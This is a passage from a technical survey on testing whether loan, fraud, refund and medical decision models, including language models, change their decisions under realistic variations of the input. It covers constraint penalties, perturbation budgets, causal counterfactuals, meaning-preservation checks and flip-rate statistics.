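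A program that searches for variations must detect whether a row breaks a rule and measure how badly. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and positive otherwise.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | Sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | Smaller of the two penalties |
| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | Distance from f to the nearest listed value |
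| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | Absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |

Swapping the two sides turns ≥ into ≤, and "not equal" means "less than or greater than". The penalty for the row is the sum of the penalties for all the rules. If the borrower in the earlier example raises the loan to 11,000 and leaves the instalment at 332.14, the penalty is 33.22.

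The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how serious the violation is. One rule for a dataset of web addresses requires any address that contains "http" to contain a slash. If an address has one "http" and no slash, the penalty is the smaller of 1 and τ, which is τ, because a slash count just above zero would satisfy the inequality. Slash counts must be whole numbers, so the program has to enforce that separately. Scaling can also make a valid row appear to break a rule. Suppose a program divides open accounts by a maximum of 40 and total accounts by a maximum of 80. An applicant with 4 open accounts out of 5 then has scaled values of 0.1 and 0.0625, and appears to have more open accounts than total accounts. The program therefore has to undo the scaling before it checks the rule.

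The five data sets in *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, have between 7 and 360 rules each. Every real row should satisfy all the rules for its data set, but a row that satisfies them may still be impossible. For example, a 20-year-old with 25 years of experience passes if no rule links age to years of employment.

### How far a row may move

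V(x) includes only the rows that the constraints allow and that are close enough to x. A budget sets how close a row must be, and there are three common ways to choose it.

A scaled norm measures the distance between two rows after rescaling every column. Simonetto and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, with a limit of 0.2 for the loan data. This allows one column to move by a fifth of its range, or four columns by a tenth each. Replacing one category with another in a one-hot vector moves two coordinates by 1, a distance of √2 or about 1.41, so the limit rules out any change of category. The limit of 0.5 in Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a later search method, has the same effect. That paper acknowledges that nobody had compared the proposed measures of a noticeable change with human judgement,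 and it keeps the Euclidean distance because it is the most established. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) sets no limit and defines an attack as the smallest change that satisfies the constraints and alters the decision.

Counting the changed columns is simpler and works well for categorical columns. A limit of two changed columns is easy to explain to a bank's managers. But counting treats a new email address and a tenfold increase in income as equal changes, so Kireev and colleagues reject it.

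They propose to count what a change costs the person who makes it. If cⱼ is the cost of changing column j, the total is

c(x, x′) = Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ),

and V(x) contains every feasible row with c(x, x′) no greater than the budget. The costs can be in dollars, they apply to categories as readily as to numbers, and an increase may cost more than a decrease. They need not be proportional to the size of the change. In the home-loan data, an applicant can improve a credit score by paying someone with a perfect record to share a credit line. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap to a perfect score of 1, so that moving from s to s′ costs 10,000 · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′)) dollars. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

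A thief will spend more to get a large payment through than a small one. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of a successful attack as g(x) − c(x, x′), the attacker's gain minus the cost of changing x to x′. If the attacker wants a profit of at least τ, and the gain doesn't depend on the changes, the budget for each row is g(x) − τ. In their card-fraud data, faking the device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a different type of payment card about $20. With τ = 0, an attacker would fake the device and the email address to get a $15 payment through, and would also buy the card for a $2,000 payment.

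In their experiments, models trained to resist attacks below a fixed cost gave little protection on home loans against attackers who weighed cost against gain, and some let those attackers earn more than before. Training with a budget for each row worked better against such attackers and also helped against those with a fixed budget. However, the prices are guesses, partly based on illegal online markets, and the experiments avoid columns that depend on each other. Rough prices are acceptable if they are lower bounds, because a system that withstands an attack at a low price also withstands it at a higher one.

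Cost budgets have a more basic limitation for semantic robustness. They limit how far a row may move, but the tester still has to state the expected response. Kireev and colleagues don't require the row's true class to stay the same, because any affordable way past a detector is a threat. This does no harm in card fraud, where a payment with a stolen card is still fraud when it comes from an iPhone. But if a loan applicant's income really rises, changing a refusal to an approval may be correct. Cost budgets also don't fit clerical errors, which nobody pays to make.

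### Four expected responses

The right response to an edit can depend on why it happened. Suppose the recorded income goes from 50,000 to 50,040. If the bank corrected a rounded figure, the decision should stay the same. If the applicant had a small pay rise, the decision should stay the same or become more favourable. If the applicant forged a payslip, the right decision is the one for the true income. So the specification should record the reason for each change alongside the columns it affects.

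**No change under measurement noise.** Let eⱼ be the measurement error of column j. V(x) contains the valid rows in which each column is within eⱼ of its recorded value, and R(x, x′) contains only f(x). No useful system can meet this requirement for every applicant. If the decision had to stay the same whenever income changed by up to 50, raising income from 10,000 to 100,000 in steps of 50 would never change the decision, so income could never matter. Some applicants will always be within measurement error of the decision boundary, so the realistic aim is to count them and perhaps refer them to a member of staff.

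**No change when a protected attribute alone changes.** Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people alike. In its simplest form, two rows that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, must receive the same decision. The size of the change is irrelevant. A system that never reads the column for sex automatically passes the test for sex, even if it relies on occupation or postcode to much the same effect.

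**Movement in one direction only.** This is monotonicity. With refusal as 0 and approval as 1, it requires

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ is at least as favourable as x in some columns and equal in all the others.

Here V(x) can include large changes, because neither a doubled income nor a slightly higher one should cause a refusal. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists monotonic constraints among the differences between tabular and image models. These constraints require agreement about which changes are favourable. Higher income is clearly favourable when debt is fixed, and the recalculated debt ratio also improves. The number of open accounts is harder to classify, because a long record of credit may reassure a lender while many open credit lines may worry one. If income and debt both rise, neither row is better in every respect, so monotonicity does not determine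 the right response.

**A changed decision when the facts warrant it.** As with texts, a system that refuses everybody meets the first three requirements, so the tester also needs pairs of rows that require different decisions. The best source of these pairs is the bank's policy. If the policy caps the debt-to-income ratio at 0.4, the system must refuse a previously approved applicant whose debts grow until the ratio is 0.45. Where the policy sets no threshold, the tester can usually state only the direction in which the decision should move.

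Kireev and colleagues tested a system that ignores everything an applicant could alter, by setting all the changeable columns to zero in both training and use. Accuracy on home loans fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where random guessing gives 50.1%. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on card fraud, and only from 77.5% to 77.3% on detecting automated Twitter accounts. Requiring the same decision under every possible change would therefore make the loan model much less accurate but barely affect the Twitter model.

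### Changing a protected attribute realistically

Changing only one column can produce a row that describes no real person. If a tester changes an applicant's age from 60 to 40 but leaves 30 years of work experience, the new row describes someone who started work by age 10. Changing sex can leave a record of pregnancies in a man's medical history. If the decision flips, the reason may be that the training data contained no such row, so the system's output is arbitrary. The test can still show that the system uses the column, but it can't show how the system would treat a real person of the other age or sex.

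The tester can use a causal model to change the rest of the row to match. The model has one equation per column, which computes the column from its causes and a background term that stands for everything else about the person. In a very crude model, years of work equal age minus 18 minus the years spent out of work. The tester first uses the actual row to work out the background term, which for the 60-year-old is 60 − 18 − 30 = 12 years out of work. The tester then sets the age to 40 and recalculates every column that depends on it, which gives 40 − 18 − 12 = 10 years of work. In a fuller model, income would also change, because it partly depends on experience.

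The results depend on the accuracy of the equations. For an age of 25, the crude model gives −5 years of work, so its form can't be right for everyone. The model also assumes that the tester has the direction of each cause right, that no unrecorded factor affects several columns at once, and that the background term would have been the same if the person were a different age. Data can't confirm all of these assumptions, because different causal models may fit the same table equally well.

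The right response can also depend on a moral judgment. If women in the data earn less because employers discriminate, changing a woman's row to a man's raises the income. Some would argue that the loan decision should still stay the same, because the bank would otherwise pass on the employers' discrimination, while others would argue that income is a legitimate ground for the decision whatever its causes. The causal model makes this choice explicit, but the specification has to state which effects of the attribute may influence the decision.

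### One loan row

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. An applicant has 4 open accounts, 5 accounts in total and a fixed income. Each count may move by one, and the row must obey a rule that Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give for their credit data:

open accounts ≤ total accounts.

| | 4 in total | 5 in total | 6 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
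| 3 open | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 4 open | Valid | Original row | Valid |
| 5 open | Invalid | Valid | Valid |

The valid variations, written as (open, total), are (3, 4), (3, 5), (3, 6), (4, 4), (4, 6), (5, 5) and (5, 6). Including the original, there are eight valid rows. The ninth combination, (5, 4), breaks the rule and has a penalty of 1. If the counts didn't have to be whole numbers, the image rule with ε = 1 would also allow infinitely many rows such as 4.5 open accounts out of 5.2.

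The decision should stay the same throughout, assuming the changes are errors in the credit record. A bank might have reasons to respond to real events, such as opening one account, which leads to (5, 6), or closing one, which leads to (3, 5). A proof that treats the two counts as independent ranges must also cover (5, 4), so it can fail because of a row that cannot exist.

### Rows written out as text

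Some decision systems are language models that read the row as text. For these systems, the column order, number format and layout can also vary, and none of these changes should alter the decision. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested seven models on 3,481 rows from ten data sets. Four were typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. Every model changed 12 to 21% of its decisions when rows were written as a list, sentences, a Markdown table or JSON instead of a bare array of values, and 15 to 23% when the columns were shuffled or reversed. For each model, about a third of the rows or more received a different decision under at least one of six such rewrites. For the models with openly available weights, repeating the identical request changed far fewer decisions.

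These variations have an advantage over paraphrases because a program can verify that they keep the content. Zhang and colleagues verified this by recovering the original request from each rewritten one.

Number format also matters, although the evidence comes from an older model. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) had GPT-4o-mini predict a number from ten columns of synthetic data. In one setting, with 20 examples in the prompt, rounding the inputs from 15 decimal places to 10 changed the average size of the error by 5.7%. Irrelevant changes also affected TabPFN, a model built specifically for tables.

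*Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) found that GPT-5's performance was largely stable across three layouts, though DeepSeek's was less so. But it compared overall scores, which can stay stable even when individual decisions change. Zhang and colleagues found that many changed decisions were borderline cases, right about as often as wrong, so accuracy changed much less than the decisions did.

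Varying column order and number format multiplies the size of a variation set. The loan row has three columns, so they can appear in six orders. If income can also appear in three formats, such as 50000, 50,000 and 50000.00, the eight valid rows become 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 texts, and a computer can easily test all of them. Ten columns have 3,628,800 possible orders even if no values change, so the tester has to sample.

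## Checking that a variation has kept the meaning

A flip is a failure only if the variation kept every fact that the decision may depend on. Suppose a language model rewords the example complaint and drops "although my account was in credit". The system may then be right to refuse the refund, but the test will record a failure unless the tester catches the omission. The meaning of a flip rate therefore depends on how well the tester has checked the variations.

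### How altered variations distort the flip rate

Let f be the measured flip rate, q the share of variations that changed the meaning, and t the flip rate among the rest, which is the number the tester wants. If every altered variation rightly changed the decision, then f = q + (1 − q)t, and so

t = (f − q)/(1 − q).

The formula gives a lower bound, because t is higher if some altered variations left the decision unchanged. With f = 5% and q = 3.3%, the true rate is at least 1.8%, about a third of the measured rate. With q = 11.7%, the result is negative, so altered variations could account for every flip and the test has not shown that the true rate is above zero.

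The tester usually estimates q by reading a sample, as Priest did when auditing the complaint rewrites for changed facts. If 10 of 300 sampled variations have altered meanings, the estimate is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8% to 6.0%. If q is 6.0%, altered meanings could account for all of a 5% flip rate.

Worst-case robustness is affected more, because one variation that changes the meaning is enough to make an input count as a failure. If q is 3.3%, each input has ten variations and errors are independent, about 29% of inputs have at least one such variation.

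A check can also be too strict. If it discards faithful rewordings that differ greatly from the original, and those flip decisions most often, the measured flip rate will be too low, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

### Rules for numbers, dates and negation

The easiest check to run is a program that extracts every amount, date and name from both texts, converts them to a common form so that "$35" matches "35 dollars", and compares the lists. It can do the same for words that express negation, obligation or doubt. This catches a fee that changed from $35 to $45 and a "must" that became "should".

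Such rules raise false alarms when a variation adds a negation without changing the claim, as when "my account was in credit" becomes "my account was not overdrawn". They also miss errors that keep the same amounts but swap them, as when "You charged me $35 when I had $200" becomes "You charged me $200 when I had $35".

Rules can also screen out inputs before anyone rewords them. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patient's gender affects medical advice. They first removed cases with terms such as "pregnancy" or "prostate", since swapping the gender there would describe an impossible patient. Alkaeed and colleagues used a rule to catch the opposite problem, rewordings that barely differ. Their program scored the overlap between versions from 0 to 1 and requested a new one when the score exceeded 0.92. Near-copies seldom flip a decision,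 so including them lowers the flip rate.

### Embedding similarity

A sentence encoder turns each text into an embedding, and the check compares the two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and the tester keeps variations that score above some threshold. This takes milliseconds and copes with new vocabulary, but the score is a poor measure of whether two sentences assert the same thing. Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score high although they are opposites. They did not measure that pair, but others have measured similar ones. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" score 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 with three encoders, and the paper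 recommends rule-based categories for negated findings. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gives 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces the problem to how people write. Reversing an instruction changes only a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. Frias's test set shows this in the number of distinct words a text shares with the original, divided by the number of distinct words across both. This overlap is about 0.72 for a natural reversal and 0.06 for a full restatement. Cosine similarity largely follows this overlap.

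Frias then tested a program, already in use, that should raise an alarm when a rewrite no longer gives the same instruction. The program raises the alarm when cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites with changed meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.9608. A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the altered ones. Even a threshold chosen with hindsight averaged only 58% accuracy across the two groups, where guessing gives 50%. The program did worst on weakened obligations and changed quantities, which a simple rule would catch.

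These results come from one author, small sets of texts and a single deployed system. Embeddings still appear to carry some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine encoder set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score 79 to 90% of the time. But the best threshold typically differs by about 0.26 between pairs with high and low overlap, so no single threshold works for both. Retraining may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that an encoder trained further on synthetic examples of negation and hedging did much better on negation tests and about as well as before on general ones.

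### What readers thought of automated edits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to test whether such thresholds preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with near neighbours in an embedding space until a classifier changes its answer. Readers compared the original and altered texts and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so the classifier's change from positive to negative seems reasonable.

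Later papers quote this study inconsistently. Alkaeed and colleagues say in one place that it found 38% of edits changed the meaning, and in another that it found 10 to 15%. In the original, 38% is the share of edits that introduced grammatical errors, according to an automatic checker (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). The study reports its result on meaning as a pair of average ratings, which can't be converted into a value for q.

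Grammatical errors are a poor measure of changed meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) repeated the grammar check and found more errors than in the original in 56.5% of TextFooler's texts and 37.1% of GeneticAttack's, but also in 34.7% of texts in which people had chosen the replacement words.

It also matters what readers are asked. In TextFooler's own evaluation, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), readers judged whether the altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words. The same evaluation included a better test, in which readers classified the texts. Their labels for the altered and original versions agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. In *AdvExpander*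 (2020), readers classified only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of bad synonyms such as "mechanised" for the "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

Morris and colleagues then used further human ratings to set stricter limits, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, along with a grammar check. Average ratings rose to about 4. On the three data sets that people rated, the share of texts for which TextFooler found a successful edit fell from 85.0–93.2% to 5.3–13.9%. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop, and removing it alone brought the success rate back to 52.9–87.1%. But strict limits exclude good synonyms along with bad ones, so some of the lost successes may have been valid.

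### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Checking both directions matters because a rewording has added something if the original doesn't imply it, and has lost something if it doesn't imply the original. For instance, the example complaint implies "You charged me a fee on 3 March", but the shorter text doesn't imply the complaint, because it omits the amount, the allegation and the request.

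The same test can check an edit that should change the decision. If the edit keeps everything in the original and adds that the customer cites a bank statement, the new text should imply the original but not the reverse.

Alkaeed and colleagues applied this check to the 2,000 rewordings of medical questions that GPT-4o-mini had generated for them. For a question p and its rewording p′, a model approved the pair if

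P(p implies p′) ≥ 0.85 and P(p′ implies p) ≥ 0.85,

with an upper limit on contradiction as well. (The three probabilities add up to 1, so the first condition already keeps contradiction below about 0.15.) They used three entailment models, one of them trained on medical text, and kept a rewording if at least two approved it. That left 1,776.

In Frias's tests, an entailment model did no better than embeddings on new texts. It scored a faithful rewrite above an altered one 83.1% of the time on the first set and 53.3% of the time on a set written separately (confidence interval 36 to 71%). Chance would give 50%. Frias also cites earlier research that found so little negation in entailment data sets that a model can ignore negation and still score well.

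Frias deliberately gave the filter texts with altered meanings, while Alkaeed and colleagues told their generator not to change any number, negation, dosage or degree of severity. Even a weak filter lets few altered texts through if it receives few. A tester can measure how well a filter works by adding some texts with known alterations to the variations and counting how many of them it removes.

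### Language-model judges and a clinician

A language-model judge costs more than an entailment model but can follow written instructions. Alkaeed and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and a medical model called MedLLaMA3 a list of things that must not change, including symptoms, drugs, test results and certainty, and asked each for a yes-or-no judgment on 1,776 rewordings. A licensed clinician reviewed the same rewordings over three weeks without seeing the judges' answers, then rechecked those the judges had rejected.

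| Stage | Rewordings kept | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 2,000 | |
| At least two of three entailment models approve | 1,776 | 224 removed |
| Language-model judges approve | 1,753 | 23 removed |
| Clinician reviews the judges' rejections | 1,761 | 8 restored |

The clinician's first review also rejected 15 variations, the same number as the judges' rejections that the clinician later confirmed. So the judges apparently caught everything the clinician objected to, but also raised eight false alarms. Fifteen cases are few, though, and the stages were not independent, since Alkaeed and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.85 partly because the entailment models and the judges agreed well at that value.

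The clinician reviewed only rewordings that had passed the entailment check, so it is unknown how many of the 224 removed at that stage had changed the meaning. The generator's error rate could be anywhere from below 1%, if none had, to about 12%, if all had. If none had, the check discarded a tenth of the material unnecessarily.

### What 16 medical models did

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, seven of them general models and nine with extra medical training. Each model answered 100 five-option questions from each of two collections, DiagnosisQA and MedQA, and all the approved rewordings of those questions.

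On average, 7 to 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the collection. Models answered some versions correctly and others incorrectly for 15 to 37% of questions. This measure counts consistently wrong answers as stable, and the lowest value came from a small model that answered only 29% of the original MedQA questions correctly.

Medical training had no consistent effect on how often a model's answers changed. Of 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general counterpart, only one showed a statistically significant difference. The medical model did worse in that comparison, but one such result in 14 could easily be chance. Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language caused the most changes, while expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice caused few. Everyday language is also less precise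 than clinical language, so translations into it deserve the closest checking.

If 2% of the approved rewordings had in fact changed the meaning, the lowest average flip rate, 7%, would still imply a true rate of at least 5.1%. The per-question figure is more sensitive to such errors. With nearly nine rewordings per question, about 16% of the questions would include at least one rewording that changed the meaning, which is slightly more than the lowest measured per-question value.

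Some of the instability came from storing the models' weights in four bits, which the main runs did to save memory. At 16 bits, one of the steadiest models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, changed its answer on 3% of the DiagnosisQA rewordings instead of 7%, and the share of questions with mixed results fell from 20% to 12%. Of the seven other models re-run at 16 bits, one improved by as much on the same questions, and four became less stable on one measure in one of the collections.

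The study has other limits. A single clinician made the final decision, so nobody knows how often a second one would have disagreed. The models are far smaller than current frontier systems and had to answer without reasoning step by step. Real clinical notes are longer and messier than multiple-choice questions. One language model wrote every rewording.

### Keeping a variation when the experts' verdict holds

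Gourabathina and colleagues kept a variation only if the majority of physicians reached the same verdict on both versions, which avoids judging the meaning directly.

The benchmark has 1,954 medical cases, including patients' Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and exam questions, and rewrites bring the total to 6,232 texts. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender, and in the two collections with patients' own words it also made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Each text requires three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians gave 7,356 sets of answers on 2,454 of the texts. Three physicians read each of these texts, and none saw two versions of the same case. Those in the United States earned $200 an hour, which shows why such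 checks come after cheaper ones.

Gourabathina and colleagues used the majority verdict on the original text as the correct answer. For each decision separately, they dropped the cases where the majority verdict differed between the original and rewritten texts, which removed 9 to 27% of cases, depending on the decision and the rewrite. They then compared each model's accuracy on the two versions of the remaining cases.

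| Model and decision | Rewrite | Cases | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, manage at home | Colourful tone | 164 | 78.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o, see a clinician | Uncertain tone | 202 | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, test or referral | Uncertain tone | 193 | 80.6% | 57.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, test or referral | Colourful tone | 191 | 75.3% | 77.9% |

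Averaged over all decisions and rewrites, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1, 13.0 for Qwen, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 and 1.3 for MedGemma. The filter made little difference in the first row of the table. Without filtering, Qwen's accuracy across all the patients' posts and messages fell from about 77% to 66%. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

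The physicians' accuracy hardly changed on the filtered cases because the filter kept only cases where their majority had stayed the same. Only the unfiltered cases can show that models are more sensitive than physicians. On those cases, physicians' accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points when the gender changed, while Qwen's fell by about 10 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 15.

The filter also removes some faithful rewrites. Different physicians read the two versions, so the majority answer may change only because the panel changed. If each physician gives the usual answer 80% of the time, the majority answers of two three-physician panels will differ on 18.6% of cases even when both panels read identical texts.

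The check also passes some texts whose meaning has changed, because a yes-or-no recommendation can stay the same when the facts differ. An appendix to the paper calls the remaining drop in accuracy a conservative lower bound on sensitivity to surface features. The limitations section is more careful, and correctly states that an unchanged recommendation does not prove two texts clinically equivalent. In one rewrite, "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", which arguably describes a milder symptom. The physicians still recommended both a visit and a test or other resource, while four of the five models stopped recommending either.

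### Choosing a criterion

The swallowing example would probably fail the strict meaning check used by Alkaeed and colleagues, who told their judges to reject any change in severity or certainty. That rule doesn't work for testing hedged language, because hedging changes the stated certainty by design. The physicians' verdict is a better criterion here because it lets testers check whether a model changes its advice when doctors would not.

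For the bank's complaints, checking the facts is better than relying on staff verdicts. The specification already lists the protected facts and requires that tone not affect the refund. If the bank's staff give polite customers more refunds, their verdicts will change with the tone, and a filter based on those verdicts will discard the rude rewordings needed for the test. The same applies to most tests for discrimination, because the experts may share the bias being tested for.

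Checking the meaning also lets testers reuse one set of approved rewordings for any decision that depends on the same facts, whereas checking that the correct answer is unchanged requires new verdicts for each decision. But a rewording that keeps the meaning can still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in a text given to a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

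A tester who can run both checks can report a separate flip rate for the variations that pass each one. The choice of check hardly matters if the two rates are close, but if they differ, the variations that passed only one check are the ones to read.

### Checking altered table rows

A program first checks each table row against every domain constraint, written in a grammar such as that of Simonetto and colleagues, and rejects any row that breaks one. It can do this for millions of rows. When a decision system reads the row as text, the program can also check that each new layout keeps the values, which reduces q to zero for that kind of variation.

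A row can satisfy every rule and still be unrealistic, because a rule may be missing. Checking the rules against real data can reveal a wrong rule, since some genuine row will break it, but not a missing one, since the impossible rows it would exclude never appear in the data. Suppose a 23-year-old applicant has six accounts, the oldest 60 months old and the average age 59 months. Simple rules accept the row because the average doesn't exceed the maximum and the applicant was 18 when the first account opened. A loan officer would question whether someone that young had opened six accounts within a few months.

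Experts can look for such combinations with a test that Morris and colleagues used for text. They showed people a mix of real and altered film-review sentences and asked which were which. People were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler's edits and 58.8% after the stricter limits, compared with 50% for guessing. A bank could show its loan officers 100 rows, half of them altered. Guessing usually gets between 40 and 60 right, so a clearly higher score means that something about the altered rows is odd. The officers can say what it is, and their answers often suggest a new rule.

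Some real applicants have very unusual records, so a row can look odd and still be possible. A reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar will remove rows like those applicants' from the test.

Reviewers also have to compare each altered row with its original, because a realistic row may still be the wrong variation. In the loan example, the original row has 4 open accounts out of 5, and all seven variations obey the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. If the changes stand for errors in the credit record, six of the seven need only one error. For example, (5, 6) means the record is missing an open account. The seventh, (3, 6), needs two errors, because the record must list a closed account as open and omit another closed account. Whether to keep it depends on how often lenders make such errors, which someone who works with credit records is more likely to know than the person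 who wrote the rules.

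## Measuring how often decisions change under sampled variations

A tester can't list every paraphrase of a complaint, so has to sample them. The sample shows how often decisions change and, if drawn properly, gives an upper limit on how often they would change in further draws from the same source.

### The procedure

A bank testing its refund system would proceed as follows.

1. Draw complaints at random from those the system will handle, and fix their number before looking at any decision.
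2. Draw variations of each complaint from a stated sampler. The description should cover the rewriting model and its version, the instructions, the list of styles and any filter on meaning.
3. Run the system on the original and every variation. Record what the customer would receive, as well as any score behind the decision.
4. Run some of the texts again unchanged.
5. Add positive controls, which are edits to a relevant fact. If these don't affect the decision either, a low flip rate may only mean that the system ignores the text.

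The fourth step matters because many commercial models give different answers to the same request. *Prism-1* (2026) sent 31 identical copies of each question to two such models, Jev and Mercury Decide. The answer changed in 1.3% of cases for Jev and 0.7% for Mercury Decide.

Suppose the system pays a refund with probability pᵤ when it reads wording u. Two runs on that wording disagree with probability 2pᵤ(1 − pᵤ). One run on u and one on another wording v disagree with probability

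pᵤ(1 − pᵥ) + pᵥ(1 − pᵤ) = pᵤ(1 − pᵤ) + pᵥ(1 − pᵥ) + (pᵤ − pᵥ)².

Averaged over wordings, the first two terms on the right equal the rate at which decisions differ between identical runs. The tester can subtract this from the rate for reworded complaints to find the part due to wording. If decisions differ 4% of the time for reworded complaints and 1% for identical ones, the wording accounts for 3 percentage points. Both rates must refer to the same decision on the same complaints.

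Tests for discrimination need a further baseline, because changing a customer's name or dialect also changes the wording, and any rewording may flip some decisions. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses harmless paraphrases as the baseline for judging the effect of changing the name or dialect.

### Three ways to count disagreement

Suppose the system pays a refund on the original complaint and is then tested on 36 rewordings of it. The average flip rate is the share of rewordings whose decision differs from the original's, while pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of rewordings whose decisions differ from each other. If k of m rewordings receive a refund, this second share is 2k(m − k)/(m(m − 1)). The simplest measure records only whether the rewordings received different decisions.

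| Rewordings that receive a refund | Flip rate | Pairwise disagreement | Mixed outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 36 | 0% | 0% | No |
| 35 of 36 | 2.8% | 5.6% | Yes |
| 18 of 36 | 50% | 51.4% | Yes |
| 0 of 36 | 100% | 0% | No |

In the last row, the rewordings all receive the same decision, which differs from the decision for the original. This can happen when a rewriting model tidies every text in the same way.

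The share of inputs with mixed outcomes also depends on how many variations the tester draws. If each rewording independently had a 1% chance of an unusual decision, about 10% of complaints would show mixed outcomes after 10 rewordings and 30% after 36. Readers therefore can't directly compare shares from studies that used different numbers of rewordings. Even the 30% figure understates how many complaints have some wording that flips the decision, because a deliberate search can find wordings that random draws miss.

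### The complaint audit

Priest's audit follows most of this procedure. It uses complaints from a public database run by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After exploring 2,000 of them, Priest preregistered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every new complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. This produced 72,000 texts.

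Each GPT model then decided the complaints it had rewritten, and Jev decided both sets. Jev is a typed decision model which, according to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), answers questions with a choice, a score or a probability. For the main comparison, Priest set a cut-off on Jev's probability of a monetary remedy so that Jev awarded one as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

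| System | Two versions of a complaint disagree | Complaints with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

These figures count only whether the customer gets money. They look low partly because the systems refuse most complaints however the customer words them. GPT-4o-mini paid on 8.6% of texts, and its decisions differed in 3.8% of pairs. In half of those pairs, or 1.9% of all pairs, only the first version got money. So when one version of a complaint gets money, a second version gets none 22% of the time (1.9/8.6). For GPT-5-mini, which paid on 11.4% of texts, the figure is 28%.

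Average differences between groups were much smaller. Styles meant to suggest older, college-educated or higher-status writers received slightly more generous remedies, and place had no detectable effect. On the 1,000 held-out complaints, the largest gap in the rate of monetary remedies was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. When Priest added the 2,000 exploratory complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high- and low-status styles was 0.84 points, with a confidence interval reaching 1.11. Because GPT-4o-mini rarely awarded money, this gap means that low-status styles received it about 8% less often than high-status ones.

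Such gaps can be small even when many individual decisions change, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If a casual style causes ten customers to lose a refund and ten others to gain one, the gap is zero but 20 decisions have changed.

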